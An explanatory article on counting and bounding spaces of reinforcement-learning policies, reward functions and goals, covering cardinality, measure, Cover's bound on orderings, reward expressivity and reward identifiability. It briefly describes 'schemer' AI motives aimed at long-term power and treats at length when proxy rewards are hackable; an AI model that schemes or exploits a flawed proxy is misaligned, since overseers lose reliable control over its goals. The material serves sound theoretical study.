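# Counting and bounding the space of possible AI policies, reward functions and goals

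## What is being counted, and three ways to measure its size

Many arguments about artificial intelligence rest on the size of a set. Some writers hold that far more goals are harmful than harmless, so a powerful system with an unknown goal is probably dangerous. Others hold that most goals give a system reason to keep its options open, or that training cannot settle what a system will do in new situations, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training data. These are called counting arguments because they infer that an X is more likely than a Y from the fact that the space contains more Xs. Bounds on the same spaces can limit how many candidates a set contains, how many examples suffice to single one out, or how many bits it takes to write one down.

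All such arguments need a definite space to count in. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a task that unfolds in steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes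 later rewards count for less.

One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states (a start s0, a good state G and a bad state B) and two actions, a1 and a2. In its simplest version, a1 always leads from s0 to G, and a2 always leads from s0 to B. Both actions lead from G and B back to s0. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves G and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in s0 and always takes a1 there gets a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + ..., or about 4.74. An agent that always takes a2 there gets 0.

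A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its action at s0 has an expected return of about 2.37. The most general policies base each choice on the full history of states and actions so far.

### Three meanings of "goal"

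Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write a goal down as a reward function, which assigns numbers to states, transitions or outcomes. This practice rests on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some number that the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) set out to test this hypothesis, so it needed a way to describe tasks without mentioning reward. It considered three: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The paper illustrates the need for orderings with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best policy, but an ordering of policies can also specify whether walking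 into the fire is worse than standing still.

"Goal" can therefore also mean a ranking of policies, and many reward functions correspond to the same ranking. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to the form of a sentence and the ranking to its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over policies that the whole reward function produces. In the three-state example, multiplying every reward by 5 and then adding 10 changes every return but not how any two policies compare.

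"Goal" also has a psychological meaning, a motive inside the system that steers what it does. Abel and Ho mention a test from animal research in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal and not merely a habit. Motives are harder to count than rewards or rankings because different motives can produce identical behaviour, so even a complete count of behaviours would not settle the number of motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on which motives AI training favours, describes three candidates. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence to gain long-term power for its own goals. A kludge pursues a mix of proxies that happened to be rewarded in training. The optimal versions of all three motivate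 the same behaviour.

### The basic counts

Deterministic policies that depend only on the current state are the easiest objects to count. Each of the |S| states has |A| possible actions, and the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so there are |A|^|S| policies. The three-state example has 2^3 = 8 policies. Ten states and four actions give 4^10 = 1,048,576, and a hundred states and four actions give about 1.6 × 10^60.

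Giving the agent memory makes these figures far larger. Suppose the agent in the three-state example makes three decisions. At the first it has seen one of 3 states; at the second, one of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 records of a state, an action and another state; at the third, one of 108 records. A deterministic policy chooses between two actions for each of these 129 histories, which makes 2^129 policies, or about 6.8 × 10^38. If the policy may depend only on the current state and the step number, there are 2^9 = 512. With ten states and four actions, memory over just two decisions raises the count from about a million to about 7 × 10^246. Many of these policies behave alike, however. A policy that begins with a1 never produces a history whose first action is a2, so two such policies that differ only on those histories always act the same way.

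A neural network computes its output from weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than storing its policy as a table. A network with N weights of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings. For a toy network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits, that is 2^16,000, or roughly 10^4,816. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a language model with about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At 16 bits per weight, its number of possible settings has some 34 billion digits. Many settings compute the same function, so 2^(bN) is only an upper limit on the number of functions the network can compute.

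Reward functions have no such formula, because a reward can be any real number. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents a reward function over states as a vector with one real entry per state. In the three-state example, each reward function is a point in three-dimensional space, which contains infinitely many points.

### Countable and uncountable sets

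Two sets have the same cardinality if their members can be matched one to one, with nothing left over on either side. For finite sets, this means having the same number of members. An infinite set, however, can have the same cardinality as a part of itself. For example, the whole numbers match the even numbers, because each n pairs with 2n. A set is countable if it is finite or matches the whole numbers, which means that some list, possibly endless, contains all its members. Computer programs are countable because each is a finite string of symbols, and one can list the strings in order of length.

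Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, published in 1891, shows that some sets cannot be listed. He gave it for infinite sequences of two symbols, but it also applies to the policies of an agent that has two actions and runs forever. Each history is a finite record, so the histories can be listed as h1, h2, h3 and so on. Suppose that all the deterministic policies on these histories could also be listed, as π1, π2, π3 and so on. Define a new policy that, at each history hk, takes the action that πk does not take there. For example, if π1 takes a1 at h1, π2 takes a1 at h2 and π3 takes a2 at h3, the new policy takes a2, a2 and a1 at those histories. The new policy differs from every πk at hk, so it is missing from the list. This works for any list, so the set of these policies is uncountable.

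The real numbers are uncountable for much the same reason, and mathematicians call their cardinality that of the continuum. Nearly every set that one might want to compare in a finite MDP has this cardinality. In the three-state example, a stochastic policy is given by the probability of taking a1 in each state, so the stochastic policies form a cube with sides of length 1. The reward functions fill all of three-dimensional space, but both sets have the cardinality of the continuum.

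A short interval contains as many numbers as a long one. Dividing by 1,000, for example, matches the numbers from 0 to 1 with those from 0 to 0.001. Adding dimensions doesn't increase the cardinality either. Merging the decimals 0.x1x2x3... and 0.y1y2y3... into the single decimal 0.x1y1x2y2x3y3... matches the points of a square with those of a line, after some care with numbers such as 0.4999... and 0.5. The reward functions that give G between 0.500 and 0.501 are therefore as numerous, in Cantor's sense, as all reward functions together. Showing that infinitely many reward functions are harmful doesn't show that they outnumber the harmless ones, since both sets may have the same cardinality. Cardinality can distinguish two spaces when at least one is finite, or when one is countable and the other is not, as with programs and the behaviours they might compute. Other comparisons need a finer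 measure of size.

### Measure

A measure gives subsets of a space weights of zero or more, and the weights of separate pieces add up. Length, area and volume are measures. If the whole space has weight 1, the measure is a probability, and "most" can mean "more than half the weight". Under the uniform measure on the numbers from 0 to 1, the interval from 0.500 to 0.501 has weight one thousandth, which matches the intuition that it is a small part of the whole.

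A set can have measure zero without being empty. In the cube of stochastic policies, the eight deterministic ones are the corners, which have no volume. A whole face of the cube has no volume either, though it contains as many points as the cube. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) use this fact to simplify a proof in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They leave out every environment in which some transition has a probability of exactly zero, which doesn't change any integral. This is valid for averages over environments, but the omitted set includes the three-state example, where every transition is certain or impossible, and any board game without dice. A result about "almost all" environments therefore may not hold for these.

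There is also no neutral measure on the space of all reward functions. If the real line is cut into intervals of length 1 and each gets the same weight, the total is either zero or infinite, never the 1 that a probability distribution requires, so someone has to choose a distribution. Turner and colleagues consider several families, including distributions that draw each state's reward independently from the same source, say uniformly between 0 and 1, and degenerate ones that put all the weight on a single reward function. In their main example, the agent can go left or right. Going left is optimal with probability 1 if all the weight is on a reward for one particular state on the left, and with probability 0 if that reward is moved to a state on the right. They acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to look like seems, so far, to depend on one's prior beliefs, and they then look for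 a sense of "most" that depends less on those beliefs.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a fixed language. A table of a policy for a hundred states and four actions takes 200 bits, two per state. "Take a1 everywhere" is far shorter, and stays short even if the number of states grows to a million. Such regular policies are rare. There are 2^200 policies for the hundred states but fewer than 2^190 strings shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand can have a description that short, whatever the language.

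Which policies get the short descriptions depends on the language. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of a translator, which is a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but it may change the ranking of one that takes twenty. Finite descriptions are countable and real-valued reward functions are not, so almost every such function has no finite description. Anyone who uses description length must therefore restrict or round the rewards first.

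Description length becomes a weight if each object with an L-bit description receives 2^(−L). The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. Each extra bit halves the weight, so this weighting can express the expectation that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones.

### One example, three answers

In the three-state example, a reward function now gives each state a number from 0 to 1. The agent's only real choice is at s0, where the better action depends on whether G or B has the higher reward. If the two rewards are equal, both actions are optimal. How common are such ties?

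The ties form a flat slice of the cube of reward functions. The slice and the rest of the cube both have the cardinality of the continuum, but the slice has zero volume, so a tie has probability 0 under the uniform measure.

For description length, we round each reward to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, and use a language with two kinds of sentence. A 0 followed by one 8-bit number gives all three states the same reward and takes 9 bits. A 1 followed by three 8-bit numbers gives each state its own reward and takes 25 bits. The 256 short sentences have a total weight of 256 × 2^(−9), or one half, and all of them describe ties. The long sentences have the other half of the weight, and one in 256 of them describes a tie, which adds 1/512. Ties therefore have 257/512 of the weight.

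| Yardstick | G and B tie | One has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality, before rounding | continuum | continuum |
| Uniform measure, before rounding | 0 | 1 |
| Plain count, after rounding | 65,536 | 16,711,680 |
| Weight by description length, after rounding | 50.2% | 49.8% |

An analyst could therefore report, without any arithmetic error, that ties are as numerous as the rest, that they practically never happen, or that they are slightly more likely than not. Rounding accounts for little of the gap between the last two reports, since it raises the probability of a tie only from zero to 1 in 256. The short sentences account for nearly all of it, and in a language without them the probability would again be 1 in 256.

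### Four questions to put to every case

The size of the space depends on how policies are defined. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies if policies see only the current state, but the number has 247 digits if they also remember the previous step. The kind of object being studied matters too, since a result about reward functions does not apply to rankings or motives without a further argument.

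**Which objects count as the same?** The eight policies of the three-state example fall into two groups of four, because the actions at G and B make no difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a general result of this kind. When some actions are equivalent, there are fewer visit distributions (the discounted totals of time that the agent spends in each state) than policies. Merging duplicates can also change proportions. If the agent has a third action that leads from s0 to G, two thirds of all policies go to G, but if the two actions that lead there are counted as one, the share returns to one half.

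The probability of each policy depends on how policies are drawn. Xu and Rivera compared three methods. In their case study, with ten states and four actions, a uniform draw gives each policy a chance of 1 in 1,048,576. The second method draws a random reward for every transition and then takes an optimal policy, so policies that are optimal for many reward functions come up more often. The third gives reward to only some of the transitions, as a stand-in for simple reward functions. The weights differ enough that a classifier trained on policies from 10,000 random environments learned to tell optimal policies from random ones, chiefly by whether the policy stays put in a state. By contrast, Harwood and colleagues fixed the reward function, drew the environment uniformly, and found that each of the |A|^|S| policies is optimal in exactly the same share of environments, which is one eighth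 for three states and two actions. Their proof swaps the transition probabilities of the actions on which two policies differ. This turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where the other is, and it leaves volumes unchanged.

**Does the process that produces the system follow those weights?** Half of the eight policies in the three-state example take a2 at s0, but a programmer who solves the problem with Grand-Clément's rewards will get a1 every time. The same problem arises with neural networks, where it is harder to see. One reader, commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes motives, responds to the claim that there are vastly more schemers than fitness-seekers. The reader objects that a counting argument is invalid unless it is grounded in the network's prior, which is how likely the network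 is to favour one function over another before the training data are taken into account. That prior depends on the architecture and the training method, and a count of possible motives contains no information about either.

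## How many rankings of policies a reward function can express

Reward functions can express only some rankings of policies. The way expected return depends on behaviour puts an upper limit on how many.

### Returns as positions along a line

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent visits each pair of a state s and an action a, with visits at step t weighted by γ^t:

F(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t.

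The expected return is then J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs, so each reward is weighted by how often the agent collects it. If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is the average reward over next states.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small environment that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 to state 1. The agent starts in either state with probability one half, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies. All-0 always takes action 0, All-1 always takes action 1, Stay keeps the agent in its current state, and Switch moves it to the other state. Their occupancies are listed below, with the state before the action in each pair.

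| Policy | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All-1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each policy is a point with four coordinates. A reward function also has four numbers, one per pair, so it defines a direction in the same space. Computing J amounts to projecting the points onto a line in that direction, and the ranking is their order along the line.

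For each state, the total occupancy must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy of the pairs that lead there. That gives |S| equations for |S||A| coordinates, so the points lie in a space of d = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is a plane for the four policies above.

### Counting the orderings

In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counted the rankings of n paintings that an art judge can produce by taking weighted averages of d numerical attributes. His result also applies to MDPs, where policies replace the paintings and rewards replace the weights.

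As the judge's weights change gradually, two paintings swap places in the ranking when their averages are equal. The weights for which a given pair ties form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The hyperplanes for all pairs cut the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in one region give the same ranking, so we can count the rankings by counting the regions.

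Let Q(N, d) be the number of regions for N points in d dimensions. Adding an Nth point to N − 1 old ones creates N − 1 new hyperplanes, one for each old point with which the new point can tie. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into Q(N − 1, d − 1) pieces, because a hyperplane has one dimension less than the whole space. Each piece splits an old region in two. The new hyperplanes never cross inside an old region, since weights that tie the new point with both A and B also tie A with B, and those weights lie on an old boundary. The number of regions therefore grows by

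Q(N, d) = Q(N − 1, d) + (N − 1) × Q(N − 1, d − 1).

Two points have two orderings in any dimension, and any number of points on a line have two, one from each end. For two states and two actions, N is 4 and d is 2, so the formula gives Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, and then Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. Four policies have 4! = 24 strict rankings (rankings without ties), so reward functions can produce at most half of them.

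For three states and two actions, N is 8 and d is 3. In two dimensions, sets of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points have 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 orderings respectively. Eight points in three dimensions therefore have 2 + 2×2 + 3×6 + 4×12 + 5×20 + 6×30 + 7×42 = 646 orderings, out of 8! = 40,320 permutations. Smith (2014) lists the same values, 12 and 646, and argues that no arrangement of the points gives more orderings.

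| States (two actions each) | Policies | Dimensions | Strict rankings | At most from a reward function | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 40,320 | 646 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | about 2.1 × 10^13 | 437,040 | 1 in 48 million |

The share shrinks quickly because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, while the number of dimensions grows only linearly. With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,576 policies in 30 dimensions. A cruder bound, which counts regions as if the hyperplanes were unrelated, shows that reward functions produce fewer than 10^310 strict rankings, out of a total that has about 5.86 million digits.

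The true numbers can be lower than these upper bounds. Cover states his result for points in "general position", with no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on. The corners of a parallelogram meet that condition but have only 8 orderings, because opposite sides are parallel and so two pairs of points always swap order together. The four policies form a parallelogram whenever actions have no effect on the next state. With three states, the four policies that share an action in one state always lie in a plane. Those four have 12 orderings rather than 24, which lowers the bound from 646 to 634, and there are six such groups, so the true maximum is lower still. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, a 2021 paper on orderings of this kind, credits Edelman and Stanley with a tight upper bound on their number.

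The count proves that some rankings match no reward function. If reward functions produce at most 12 of 24 rankings, at least 12 can't be produced. The proof is non-constructive, so it doesn't identify any of these rankings. They also can't be identified from the number 12 alone. Cover compares the corners of a quadrilateral with a triangle that has a fourth point inside it. Both sets of points have 12 orderings, but any corner of the quadrilateral can come first, while the point inside the triangle can never come first or last.

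The argument also applies to larger environments. N points can appear in every order only if d is at least N − 1. An environment with a single state meets this condition with equality. With two or more states and two or more actions, |A|^|S| − 1 is larger than |S|(|A| − 1), so every such environment has rankings that no reward function produces.

### A ranking that no reward function produces

The table of occupancies makes it possible to name one. Three times the Stay row plus the Switch row equals (3, 1, 1, 3), and so does twice the All-0 row plus twice the All-1 row. Because returns are linear in occupancies, every reward function satisfies

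3 J(Stay) + J(Switch) = 2 J(All-0) + 2 J(All-1).

If Stay and Switch both had higher returns than All-0 and All-1, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can rank both of them above the other two.

The equation rules out exactly 12 rankings. In eight of them, both policies in one pair rank above both in the other. In the other four, the pairs alternate and Stay comes first or last, as in Stay, All-0, Switch, All-1. Reward functions can produce the other 12 rankings, so this environment reaches Cover's ceiling. Skalse and colleagues wrote software to list the rankings that reward functions can express here, which also found 12.

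Stay and Switch are the two policies that take different actions in the two states. Abel and colleagues used this task, which resembles the logical function "exclusive or", to show that each of their three notions of a task has cases that no Markov reward function captures. In a Markov reward function, the reward depends only on the current step.

A set of acceptable policies counts as expressible if some reward function makes all of them optimal and no others. No reward function can do this for Stay and Switch. They take different actions in each state, so if both are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, which makes All-0 and All-1 optimal too. An ordering of policies that puts Stay and Switch on top fails for the same reason. Some orderings of trajectories can't be expressed either. Suppose the agent makes one decision in each of two states, and taking different actions is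 good while repeating an action is bad. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same state-action pairs, at the same steps, as the two bad ones. The good trajectories' returns therefore have the same sum as the bad ones', so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones.

A more familiar example is the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If the agent may start in any square, and always going left and always going up are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every square. A policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is therefore optimal too. The reward function can't rule out this policy because the agent's position doesn't record which way it moved before.

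These results limit which rankings of all the policies a reward function can express, but a reward function can still make any chosen deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues note that one way to do this is to give a reward of 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The only other optimal policies are then those that differ from it only in states it never reaches. The limit may therefore never affect a designer who cares only about fully optimised behaviour, but it matters more to one who also cares which mistakes an imperfect agent makes.

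### Testing whether a task is expressible

Abel and colleagues give an efficient way to test whether a task is expressible. They treat the rewards as unknowns and write each requirement that one policy beat another as a linear inequality. They then use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. The task is expressible if and only if the best margin is above zero. Putting Stay and Switch above All-0 and All-1 is not expressible, because the equation above rules out a positive margin.

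There are |A|^|S| policies, so comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would be slow. The algorithm instead checks only the neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change one state. If the acceptable policies are better than all their neighbours, no such series can leave the acceptable set, so the optimum lies inside it. A series that starts outside the set must pass through a neighbour to enter it, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour and is therefore worse than the acceptable policies.

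The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description. This helps when the task is a short list of acceptable policies, but a complete ranking of all policies is itself exponentially long. The result also depends on allowing any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for it. There may also be no single reward function that expresses a task in several environments, even if each environment has its own reward function that works.

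Abel and colleagues then estimated how often tasks are expressible. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the test on each set, usually in environments with four states and three actions. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

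More tasks were expressible under a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. In the two-state environment, for example, if All-0, Stay and Switch have the same return, the equation implies that All-1 has it too. Under the looser criterion, a reward function can give All-1 the lowest return because the other three returns need not be equal.

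The measured shares are not the proportion of useful tasks that rewards can express, because they come from random sets of policies with no particular purpose. The acceptable ways of doing an actual job often resemble one another, and in the experiment rewards could express sets of similar policies more often. Where a suitable reward function exists, it can also help an agent to learn. In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues constructed one for their grid with the goal and the fire, modified so that the agent sometimes slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

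### When a proxy can reverse a preference

Linearity also limits how far a proxy reward, the one the system is given, can safely differ from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some policy has a strictly higher return than another policy under one function and a strictly lower return under the other function. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the return under one never lowers it under the other.

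The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning only the attic a higher reward than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. It gives some choices equal reward even though their true values differ, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

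This second proxy becomes hackable once policies can be random. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, the proxy value and the true value are both 0.5. Cleaning just the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 but a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. By the general theorem, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies alike, or if one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same return.

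In the proof, the occupancies of the stochastic policies fill a solid region of the d-dimensional space, so a small step in any direction from a point inside it leads to the occupancy of another policy. Each non-trivial reward function has a hyperplane of steps that leave its return unchanged. If the hyperplanes of two reward functions differ, some step raises one return and lowers the other. If the hyperplanes coincide, the reward functions rank all policies either alike or in opposite orders, and opposite orders also make the pair hackable.

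This argument only needs a set of policies with some volume. Skalse and colleagues therefore get the same result for the policies whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the best, and for policies that are nearly deterministic but keep a little randomness. The problem remains even if training is guaranteed to find only good policies.

With finitely many policies, the opposite holds, and a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable partner always exists as long as at least two of the policies have different occupancies. One can be found by gradually changing the reward function into its negative along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. A preference must become a tie before it reverses, and the reward function at the first such tie is unhackable with respect to the original. In the two-state environment, suppose the original ranking is All-0, Stay, All-1, Switch, from worst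 to best. Rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four pairs in the table, in order, give these policies returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the lowest two tie and the others keep their places. In each of the 12 expressible rankings, exactly two of the six pairs of policies can tie in this way without making all four policies equal.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. They recommend using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. Their theorem supports the claim that learned rewards are hackable more strongly than the claim that optimising them is unsafe. A proxy that differs from the true reward by one part in a billion is normally hackable, yet an agent that optimised it perfectly would lose almost no true reward. The definition of hackability doesn't consider the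 size of the loss or the chance that training will ever compare the two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely in practice, giving the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call the definition arguably too strict and suggest versions that would ignore small differences or weight policies by how likely training is to reach them.

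Later work has kept the definition but applied it to smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and repeats that it is strict. One of the paper's guarantees covers only the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. The theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, which is much weaker than unhackability over all policies.

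### Goals as preferences over histories

The results on the limits of expressibility assume that any ranking of policies could be a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) instead starts from preferences over the agent's histories of observations and actions, or over probability distributions of histories when chance is involved. The goal does not refer to a particular environment, which only determines which histories can occur.

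Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed:

- Completeness requires a verdict, possibly indifference, on any two distributions.
- Transitivity rules out cycles.
- Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- Continuity requires that, if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B.

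If the preferences meet these conditions, a utility function u on histories exists, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises u. This reward generally depends on the entire history. Under a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists exactly when all five conditions hold.

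They use this result to explain Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. In one, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both produce the same histories, so a preference between them is not a preference over outcomes. The task of taking a different action in each state breaks the fifth condition, because the value of an action depends on what the agent did earlier.

A reward that also depends on the previous step can produce the ranking that no Markov reward could. In the two-state environment, for example, the agent could lose 1 whenever it has just changed state and then repeats its previous action. Stay and Switch never incur this penalty. All-0 incurs it once if the agent starts in state 1, and All-1 incurs it once if the agent starts in state 0, so both have an expected return of −0.25.

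Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express every ranking. Consider a fifth policy, Swap-once, which moves to the other state and then stays there. It behaves like All-1 from state 0 and like All-0 from state 1, while Stay behaves like All-0 from state 0 and like All-1 from state 1. Stay and Swap-once together therefore produce the same histories, with the same probabilities, as All-0 and All-1 together. The two pairs have the same total return under any reward, so no reward can rank both Stay and Swap-once above both All-0 and All-1. Someone who wanted this ranking would care how the agent's behaviour in one possible history compares with its behaviour in another that did not happen, and expected utility cannot represent that preference.

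Some ordinary goals also break the conditions. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected energy balance at zero or above. Plan A makes 1 delivery with a balance of 0, and plan B makes 5 with a balance of −1, so only A is allowed. Now mix each plan equally with plan C, which makes no deliveries and has a balance of +1. The mixture with B averages 2.5 deliveries with a balance of 0, and it beats the mixture with A, which averages only 0.5. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained goals and also discuss an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. Suppose this agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its dislike is strong enough, its best choice is whichever reward it did not receive first, so it must remember the first reward to follow the best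 policy.

A reward function can also produce several numbers at each step instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards of this kind can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra range requires breaking at least one of their conditions. The disagreement is therefore about which rankings should count as goals. Those who accept the conditions can regard the rankings that single-number rewards cannot express as incoherent or badly described, but anyone who wants a constraint such as the robot's energy limit has to give up at least one condition or find another way to state the task.

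## How many goals fit the same behaviour

An agent's reward function determines how it ranks every policy, but more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal.

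This set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Many other functions fit too. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state: the observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In the three-state example, an agent that goes from s0 to G shows only that G's reward is at least as high as B's, and half of the cube of reward functions meets that condition. Ng and Russell narrow the choice by looking for rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but that preference comes from the designer, not the behaviour.

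### Eighteen numbers, three of which matter

A reward that can also depend on the action and the next state s′ has the form R(s, a, s′). With three states and two actions, it consists of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the changes to these numbers that an observer could never detect.

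Some changes only redistribute reward among the possible results of an action. If a1 leads to G or B with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two results have the same average as 2 and 2, and only the average affects the expected return. In the three-state example, each action has just one possible result, so the rewards for the other two are never received and can take any value. In both cases, the rewards for each of the six state-action pairs can vary with two degrees of freedom without changing the expected return, giving 12 in total.

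Potential shaping accounts for another 3. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. The additions cancel because the agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

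That leaves 18 − 12 − 3 = 3 numbers. For example, choosing Φ so that a2 earns an average reward of 0 in every state leaves one number per state, the average reward for a1. These three numbers determine how policies rank. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so one of the three degrees of freedom only sets the scale. With ten states and four actions, there are 400 numbers, of which 360 redistribute reward, 10 shape it and 30 remain. In general, |S|(|A| − 1) numbers remain, which is also the dimension of the set of policy occupancies.

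Reward functions that differ only in these ways can look like quite different goals. In the three-state example, the following three give every policy exactly the same return from s0 when γ is 0.9:

- Leave-G pays 1 whenever the agent leaves G.
- Enter-G pays 0.9 whenever the agent enters G.
- Press-a1 pays 0.9 whenever the agent takes a1 in s0, wherever that leads.

Shaping with Φ equal to 1 at G and 0 elsewhere turns Leave-G into Enter-G. Enter-G and Press-a1 differ only on moves that never happen. Someone who watches the agent only in this environment cannot tell whether its goal is the state G or the action a1.

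### Which data settle which numbers

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions would still fit an unlimited amount of a given kind of data. The table applies their theorems to an environment with three states, two actions and a fixed starting state, where all 18 transitions are possible.

| Unlimited data of one kind | Numbers left free, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | 0 |
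| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | 3 (shaping) |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | 4 (shaping and scale) |
| Actions of an agent that makes Boltzmann mistakes | 15 (redistribution and shaping) |
| Actions of an optimal agent | 18, within limits set by inequalities |

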